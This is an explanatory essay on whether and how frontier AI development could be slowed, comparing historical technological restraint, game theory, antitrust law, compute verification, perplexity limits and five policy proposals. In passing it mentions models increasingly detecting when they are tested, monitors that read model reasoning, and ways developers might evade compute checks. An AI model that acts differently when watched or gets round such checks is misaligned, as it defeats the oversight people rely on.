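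Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, told President Truman that three of the commission's five members, including himself, opposed developing the bomb at that time. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control and develop the bomb if that failed. Dean warned that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly". Henry Smyth, who voted with Lilienthal, pointed out that a decision to wait is easier to reverse than a decision to proceed at full speed.

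In January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The United States tested its first in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design three years later.

In 1949, Oppenheimer signed a statement saying that a super bomb "should never be produced". He dropped his opposition less than two years later, in 1951, largely because he considered a Soviet bomb inevitable, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. That explanation is compatible with his own remark about technical sweetness. At his 1954 security hearing, he said the committee had made clear that its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent", according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

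People still disagree about whether a renunciation would have worked. The physicist Herbert York, the first director of America's second nuclear weapons laboratory, argued in his 1970s article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been right. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both may be right. Even if the Soviets had gone ahead, the United States might have lost little by waiting, because it had far more atomic bombs and expected to detect the first Soviet test.

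### The Soviet programme that broke a treaty

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons. The convention has no inspection system. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but hid a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people at its height.

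In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992 and ordered it to stop.

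Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts gives the Soviet Union's violation of the ban as his best example of how governments will do something widely regarded as unethical if they think they can do it in secret. It is also the most discouraging case for anyone who wants an AI treaty, because the Soviet Union had agreed to the ban and still ignored it for two decades.

### Restraint in biology

Biologists have a better record of holding back, although most of their restraint has been temporary or incomplete.

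In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape and infect people. They had no legal power to enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere complied. The moratorium ended in February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments and still ruled some out. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe. By 1978 a company had used the technique to make human insulin.

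The Asilomar moratorium on recombinant DNA research is probably the most popular historical model for an AI pause. It lasted seven months, the scientists had a definite question to answer, and the biotechnology industry barely existed yet.

The US government has twice restricted funding for some gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more dangerous in order to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to catch. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected about twenty projects, and officials later exempted roughly half. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for risky proposals. Scientists were still arguing about the benefits. In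 May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind, but neither order could stop work funded by other governments.

Human cloning has had a longer and wider ban. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning. Dozens of countries banned the practice itself, though the United States has never passed a national ban. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the biology is probably no longer the main obstacle, but nobody has proved that a cloned human was born.

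Researchers have mostly refrained from heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit, but there is at least one known exception. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. About 75 countries prohibit the practice. The restraint may be weakening, because by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing.

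The most recent case is mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. The molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in Science that nobody should create one without convincing evidence that it would be safe, and they asked funding bodies not to support such work. They set no end date for this request, and they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave up the project.

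The call not to build mirror bacteria resembles what some people want for superintelligence, because experts acted before anyone had built the bacteria. But mirror bacteria have no customers or investors, and researchers can get most of the medical benefits from mirror-image molecules without making a living cell.

### Restraint when the prize was large

AI Impacts has looked for cases in which more was at stake. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology, but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three of them, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up:

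| Technology | What people gave up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight (geoengineering) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups, which prevented experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local protests that became national movements, political decisions and memorable accidents |
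| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines faster | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards |

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but those for geoengineering and vaccine tests are as large as the trillions that Amodei expects AI to earn.

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) explains how the restraint worked. Scientists could shut down a new field just by treating it as disreputable. After Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it increased more than twentyfold in two years. Regulators were cautious because people blame them if something they approve goes wrong and rarely thank them if it goes well. Limits on using a technology also slowed its later development. American safety rules made nuclear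 plants about ten times as expensive to build, so companies built fewer and had less chance to learn how to make them cheaper.

Korzekwa also gives the best reason to doubt that these cases tell us much about AI. It isn't clear who could have profited from the technologies. A cooler planet would benefit everyone, but no company could charge for it. Drug companies might have earned little extra from a vaccine that arrived a month sooner. An AI lab can charge for its models, so its incentive to build them may be far greater, even if their total value to the world is similar.

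Governments have also given up weapons. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The superpowers gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. These decisions are good evidence that states do not always take any weapon they can get. But many of the countries that gave up nuclear programmes had a substitute in an ally's promise to defend them with its own nuclear weapons.

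### How AI compares

The entries in this table are rough judgments. In the first three cases, the work went on.

| Case | Who could do it | Profit | Military value | Visible to outsiders? | Agreement on the harm | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Effectively one country | None | Very high | No | Low | Conventional war |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Two countries | None | High, but disputed | Tests, but not research | Divided | Atomic bombs |
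| Soviet biological weapons, 1972–92 | Many countries | None | Disputed | Barely | High in public | Nuclear weapons |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Perhaps a few hundred laboratories | Little yet | Low | Through papers and grants | Enough to justify a delay | Safer experiments |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | A few dozen laboratories | Little | Low | Through papers and grants | Divided | Other virus research |
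| Human cloning and heritable editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Small so far | Little | Often, once a child is born | High | IVF and embryo screening |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Nobody yet | Little | Uncertain | Through papers and grants | High among specialists | Mirror-image molecules |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A handful of labs, with others close behind | Very high | High | Data centres, but not what they run | Divided | Existing models and narrower AI |

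AI looks most like the biological cases in its small number of developers. Only a few labs can attempt a record-sized training run, fewer than the number of laboratories that kept to the 1974 moratorium. But those laboratories belonged to one scientific community with a few main funders, whereas the leading AI labs compete commercially and are split between two rival countries.

Of everything in the table, AI differs most in profitability from the technologies that were slowed or stopped. Maas observes that technologies were easier to give up when they needed long development with no profitable products along the way. AI yields profitable products at nearly every stage. It also has high military value, and the hydrogen bomb shows that governments may build a weapon they fear a rival might get, even when their own advisers object.

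AI development is only partly visible to outsiders. A large data centre is hard to hide, but Korzekwa points out that one training a model can look much like one updating a search engine. A government that banned hydrogen bombs could detect a violation from the explosion, but a dangerous model might give no comparable signal until somebody used it.

People agree less about the harm of AI than they did about the harm of cloning. AI researchers split almost evenly between wanting faster, slower and unchanged progress, and few people think all frontier AI is wrong in itself. Agreement could grow quickly after an accident, but a strong public reaction would be hard to steer. Chernobyl and Fukushima turned voters in several countries against nuclear power, and Korzekwa notes that the public often took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish reactors when it was also a reason to design them better.

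The substitutes for more powerful AI may be better than people assume. Customers could keep using today's models during a slowdown, and specialised AI could do some of the medical research that people want from superintelligence. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer are an encouraging precedent. They were profitable, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and manufacturers could sell replacements. It is much harder to find a substitute for a lab or government that wants to be ahead of its rivals.

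*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent the spread of something that already exists. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so limiting it would be easier than limiting today's open-weight models, for which it is mostly too late.

Most of the harm from earlier technologies threatened people other than those who profited. A superintelligence that nobody could control would also kill its makers, which gives them a reason for restraint. Grace argues that if builders really believed it would kill them, they would have no more reason to build it than to build a useless machine. However, many of them think the risk is real but small enough to take. Korzekwa adds that preventing half of all AI models might achieve very little if a single model could cause a global disaster. By contrast, the danger from nuclear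 waste grows roughly with the number of power plants, so preventing half of them removes about half of the danger.

### How far to trust the record

People who say that restraint always fails may be relying on a biased sample. The weapons that countries built are better known than the projects they cancelled at the planning stage, which may never have been recorded. Suppose people developed ten dangerous technologies and abandoned ten others, and historians know about nine of the first group and three of the second. Among the known cases, people abandoned the technology 25% of the time, but the true figure is 50%.

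Maas adds that historians may misread the cases they do know. If a government gave up a technology because of the risk, people may later assume it would never have worked. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need a lot of investigation.

The bias can also run the other way. Somebody who searches for examples of restraint will count projects that ended for other reasons, such as cost, and these are weak evidence about whether people can give up a technology that works. Maas's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, where cost mattered as well as risk, and French hovertrains, which ended because of officials' conflicts of interest. Grace's list includes chemical and biological weapons, but she admits that they may not be very useful.

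A close precedent for halting AI would be a technology that worked, earned its developers a fortune, and was wanted by rival armies, but that everyone capable of building it gave up for decades. None of the cases here meets all four conditions. That is evidence that a permanent worldwide halt would be very hard, but it doesn't show that one is impossible, because few technologies have met even the first three conditions.

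History gives much stronger support for the claim that people can delay valuable technologies. Recombinant DNA research was delayed for seven months, some American virus experiments for three years, and nuclear power in several countries for decades. Some delays probably did more harm than good. Grace cites an American ban, lasting from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

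### How a belief in inevitability can make itself true

A developer who thinks that others will build dangerous AI anyway has a reason to build it first. If enough developers think this, it will come true. The replaceability argument relies on the same belief. Grace's essay uses a simple game to show how weakly a developer can hold this belief and still have a reason to build first.

Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone and survives takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both lose 10. The average results are as follows, with A's result first:

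| | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A does better by waiting if B waits and by building if B builds, since building then reduces A's loss from 10 to 6. This is an assurance game, in which each player does best by doing what the other does.

If A thinks there is a probability *q* that B will build, A loses 10*q* on average by waiting and 1 + 5*q* by building, so A does better by building when *q* is above 20%. Two players who each think the other will probably wait, but see a 25% chance that it will build, will therefore both build. Each then loses 6 on average, when both would have lost nothing if both had waited, and each sees that its suspicion was correct.

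With the same payoffs, the result depends on the chance of catastrophe. If it is below 45%, A should build whether or not B does, and if it is above 90%, A should never build. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and a loss of 10 units is far too small for human extinction. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100 units, the 45% threshold would fall to about 8%. A player who put the risk at 10%, the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey, would then prefer to wait as long as the other player did.

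Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals' weapons programmes. The Americans raced against a German bomb project that the German army had largely given up in 1942. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that he had believed the United States was secretly making such weapons too, until he inspected American sites in December 1991 and found that it wasn't. The Americans who trusted the Soviet signature on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention were also wrong. Believing that a rival will hold back doesn't make it do so, and if Sakharov was right, no American announcement in 1949 would have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

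A lab's rivals may go ahead for reasons of their own, so people's belief that AI is inevitable is not the only thing that could make it so. But a developer who tells employees, investors and governments that nobody can stop the technology makes them less likely to try.

The effect can also work in the opposite direction. According to Maas, people in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

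## What a binding slowdown would need

Even in an assurance game, where each lab is willing to slow down if its rivals do, a lab needs a way to know that they have. Governments have the same problem with each other.

Each side needs to learn of cheating before the other gets too far ahead, though its knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose two countries agree to stop large training runs, and each can detect a secret run within a month. A country that cheated would gain about a month before the other resumed training, which both might accept. If detection took a year, a careful government would probably refuse the deal.

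A binding slowdown would also have to make cheating unprofitable. If a lab could gain $5 billion by breaking a rule and had a 50% chance of getting caught, only a fine above $10 billion would deter it. Even a huge fine might not deter a lab that expected superintelligence to make it more powerful than the government, so the stricter proposals would let somebody block a training run before it starts.

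### Why labs can't just agree among themselves

A private agreement between AI developers to slow down could break American competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. But courts usually condemn some agreements between rivals automatically, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A promise not to train or release a model looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

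Good motives may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court rejected this as a justification for the society's ban on such bids.

Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett called coordinated pausing. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that developer and all the others stop work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange this:

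| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| The labs sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because a court could condemn it automatically |
| Each lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports a rival's failure | Uncertain, but the labs could argue for the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | None under competition law |

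OpenAI's November proposal that developers agree on limits to superintelligence could run into antitrust law if the labs tried to carry it out by contract. White House support wouldn't necessarily protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials did not excuse oil companies that had fixed prices.

Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Labs can probably test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, or share reports of accidents, provided they don't exchange prices or release dates. Courts generally protect companies that lobby together, so rivals can jointly ask Congress for a limit that would be legally risky to agree on in private.

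Congress could also create an antitrust exemption. A 1993 law already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit the damages if the companies lose, but it doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests adding a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. Congress could also protect the sharing of safety information, as it did for information about cyber threats in 2015. The government could act faster by publishing guidance. It withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and new ones could cover AI safety. But guidance wouldn't stop a private company from suing, and a later administration could change it.

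So competition law is a serious obstacle to a private pact, but a much smaller one to a slowdown that the government orders.

### What inspectors could count

Large training runs need equipment that is hard to hide. The table shows roughly how many of Nvidia's H100 chips a 90-day run would need if each chip worked at half its top speed and used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The figure for today's largest runs comes from a critic of Anthropic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

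| Calculations in the run | Chips | Power | Where the number matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 260,000 | 360 megawatts | Today's largest runs |
| 10²⁶ | 26,000 | 36 megawatts | Threshold in California's and New York's AI laws |
| 10²⁵ | 2,600 | 3.6 megawatts | Threshold in sample legislation from Anthropic |
| 10²⁴ | 260 | 0.36 megawatts | Limit in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |

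Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site that uses hundreds of megawatts. AI chips are also easier to trace than most goods, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments could record each new chip when it leaves the factory and require its owner to say where it is.

Inspectors who know where the chips are would still need to find out what they are being used for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would compare snapshots from a sample of chips with the developer's training records, and rerun short stretches of the training to check that the records were genuine. The sample could be small. If 1% of a country's declared chips had been used for a forbidden run and still held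 the evidence, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

This doesn't work for chips that inspectors don't know about. Companies have already bought millions of chips without any such register, and smugglers have moved some of them. A developer can also divide a training run among several smaller sites. The slower connections between sites waste some computing power, but researchers keep finding ways to exchange less data. During later stages of training, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which can look like ordinary work for customers.

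The biggest problem is that training a model of a given ability takes less computing power over time. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ calculations will match one of today's largest runs in a little over six years. At Ho's best guess of tenfold, it will take three years. Efficiency might improve more slowly if the leading labs stopped, but a fixed limit on computing power would still weaken over time. A lasting rule would have to lower the limit, restrict research into better methods, or be based on measurements of what models can do.

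### Looking inside a lab

Embedded evaluators could see what satellites can't, such as a lab's training schedule. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. They would examine both the training process and the finished models, and report incidents. An evaluator who had read Anthropic's original schedule could tell whether its winter delay changed the company's plans, which outsiders can't determine.

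Anthropic is working with METR, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISSI, a US government body for AI safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The labs still withhold full access from evaluators, partly to protect trade secrets, as Mowshowitz notes. But evaluators could certify to a lab's rivals that it hadn't started a training run above an agreed size, without revealing those secrets.

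Amodei's model for this is bank supervision, in which government examiners work closely with the largest banks. That precedent is mixed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. An evaluator who can only write reports might likewise find weaknesses that don't get fixed in time.

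Evaluators would also do more to reduce distrust between American labs than between countries. Hot Air says that no Chinese company would let Western auditors into its labs, and American labs would presumably refuse Chinese auditors. Counting chips is less intrusive, so an agreement between the American and Chinese governments would probably rely on it more.

### Five proposals

The proposals differ most in who could enforce them:

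| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it | What would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing specific | Nobody with legal power | All training and releases |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Models past agreed thresholds, until safeguards are good enough | They don't say | Competition and all work below the current threshold |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Models with too few safeguards, and early use of new models to build better ones | A US agency | Approved training and releases, and research with older models |
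| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI development until federal rules exist | The US government | Probably the use of existing AI |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Member states and an international body | Existing models and small training runs |

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, according to NDTV Profit. No court can enforce it. So far, it may be most useful as a starting point. Amodei says it supports steps similar to embedded evaluators, and Altman thinks the companies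 could use it to discuss a shared measure of AI progress.

### Perplexity as a speedometer

The measure that OpenAI prefers is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. For *N* tokens, the log of its perplexity is

−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*

where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, the result is 0.92. A lower score means better predictions.

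In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's scores. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives more details. The third column assumes OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
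| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later internal model | 0.76 | 47% | Important new results in mathematics |
| Coming models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that new abilities emerge as perplexity falls, even though nobody can predict which ones. This makes perplexity attractive as an early warning, because a lab can track it during pretraining and stop at an agreed number. A test for dangerous hacking, by contrast, only works once someone knows what to test for. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and wait there until they can monitor models better. They might resume, for example, once they have a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

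Perplexity has serious flaws, and Pachocki admits several of them. Labs use different test texts and training data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the score has a floor, but nobody knows how low it is. Mint's *Explained* reports his warning that near this floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger increases in intelligence.

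Even the way a lab divides text into tokens changes the score. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first scores 0.8, the second scores 1.0. Labs could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on the text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

The worst flaw is that the score mostly doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mainly because OpenAI had learned to train models to reason. A limit on perplexity alone would not have covered most of that progress, and a lab that reached the limit could keep improving its model in the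 same way. OpenAI does say it would use other tests alongside perplexity.

The proposal's other weakness is enforcement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI was more specific about enforcement in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested limiting how much frontier AI could improve each year and called for an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, to audit the largest projects and track their computing power and energy use.

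### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants a federal law for frontier companies with five main parts:

1. A company would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would test the model for biological and cyber dangers, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could block its training, internal use or release.
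3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for a set period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could lengthen this, and safety work would probably be exempt.
5. A qualified agency, such as CAISSI, would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety and security.

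In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the United States regulates aircraft, with mandatory tests and a power to block or reverse a release. He now goes much further and wants the government to be able to stop a model before the company has trained it. Diario TI adds that states could pass stricter laws and that obeying the federal law wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

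Amodei prefers these thresholds to limits on computing power. That makes sense if better methods account for much of AI's progress, but it makes the agency's job harder, because it has to judge how dangerous a model will be before training, when nobody can test it. The waiting period also depends on what counts as "significantly more capable". A lab could try to avoid the wait by making a series of improvements, each too small to trigger it, so the law would need to compare each model with the last one that completed the wait.

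### A ban and a treaty

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Chinese labs could continue because the act would bind American labs but not them.

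MIRI's draft treaty is meant to solve that problem by starting with the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a thousandth of today's largest, and monitor those above 10²². They would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. A cluster at that limit, running at half its peak speed, would need about four years for a run of 10²⁴ calculations, so a secret project would be slow unless it connected many small clusters.

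The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient or cheating harder to detect. This ban is meant to address falling training costs. It would probably be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a researcher can develop a new method with a few chips and share it by email. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

If a country refused to join and built dangerous AI, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attacks on its AI facilities. MIRI accepts that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. Talks between the two governments have so far produced nothing close to one.

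### Would the rules protect the biggest labs?

Critics accuse Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation when he published his June plan. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that only established labs can afford the lawyers such rules require, so those labs will write the rules and shut out everyone else.

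Amodei replies that he wants to regulate only frontier companies, or at least to regulate them much more heavily than others. Whether a law would do that depends on its threshold. Anthropic's sample legislation, which its lobbyists circulated before the November essay, reportedly defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. That would cover a company using 1% of the computing power of today's largest runs, so the critics' objection to the draft has merit. But a much higher threshold would eventually miss dangerous models, because dangerous abilities take less computing power to reach over time. Lawmakers could use a high threshold for the expensive duties and a low one for a few basic tests.

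Hot Air also claims that the independent evaluators aren't independent, because they belong to the same movement as Anthropic's founders and share its funders and friends. Some closeness is hard to avoid because few people can evaluate a frontier model, and it doesn't prove that anyone has hidden a problem. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by paying the evaluators itself and moving them between companies.

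Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doesn't trust Anthropic to support the essay's proposals in Congress, because the one federal bill the company has backed was far weaker. As a test, he suggests that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports that bill.

### Who controls the enforcer?

An agency that can stop any frontier model has great power over an important industry. Le Pogam complains that Amodei spends pages on how to make AI safe and none on how to keep officials from misusing their power. A president could use such an agency to punish a lab that criticised him or favour one run by a friend.

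In June, Amodei warned that AI could help a government seize power, and he wanted to limit the agency to four specific risks and protect companies from "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". These limits help, and a right to appeal to the courts would too. But the broader powers in his November plan, including the power to block a model that presents no imminent risk, give officials more room for judgment.

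A worldwide halt would need much more power. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work, as Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo* reports. That claim exaggerates what it would take to control large training runs, since inspectors can watch data centres without watching everybody. But it becomes more accurate as training gets cheaper, because enforcing a halt might eventually mean monitoring thousands of researchers and small computer clusters.

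If nobody can restrain the labs, power may still end up concentrated in a few executives who control superintelligence. But a halt that applied only to private companies could leave a government free to build superintelligence in secret, so the halt would have to cover military projects too.

### The case that slowing down is wrong

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, think a slowdown would be a moral mistake even if everyone obeyed it. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

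About 60 million people die each year. If we assume, generously to the case against delay, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, then each year of delay would result in 60 million deaths. An AI catastrophe that wiped out humanity would kill more than 8 billion people. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.5% should oppose the delay, because it couldn't reduce the risk by that much. But at 10%, the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, the delay would be worthwhile if a year of work removed even a tenth of the risk.

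Accelerationists can reply that waiting might not reduce the risk. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that society learns best by using a series of gradually better models, and that stopping AGI forever is neither possible nor desirable. Better AI can also help defend against criminals and careless developers. These are good reasons to keep using and studying AI during a slowdown, which most of the proposals allow, but weaker reasons to build the next model before anyone understands the current one.

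A slowdown might also delay cures by less than it delays AI. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. For drugs that researchers can already find with today's models, cutting a year from that process would help patients as much as finding them a year earlier.

Altman seems to have moved somewhat away from accelerationism. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote in November, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

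### The case that pacing is too little

Other critics think Amodei's plan would leave the main danger in place. Sanders said that people racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. Representative Ro Khanna told Amodei in September that he should have called for a ban on self-improving AI, and Khanna also wanted criminal penalties for companies whose AI breaks the law, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

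Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects more specifically that Amodei's waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He seems right about the waiting periods, since a lab could make a much bigger improvement each time it was allowed to use a new model. The fifth principle could stop the acceleration, but only if the agency set strict thresholds, and Amodei doesn't suggest any.

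Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that even strict thresholds would work. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Judging the danger has become harder because recent models more often detect that they are being tested.

Amodei's best defence is his argument, made in September, that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if the labs used it to work on alignment. People who expect alignment to take decades will disagree, and no experiment has settled how long it will take.

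Supporters of a halt also have to say when it should end. If nobody can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, that is a strong reason not to build more powerful models yet, but it also makes it hard to know when it would be safe to start again. A halt would therefore need a large programme of safety research and somebody whom rival governments trusted to judge the results.
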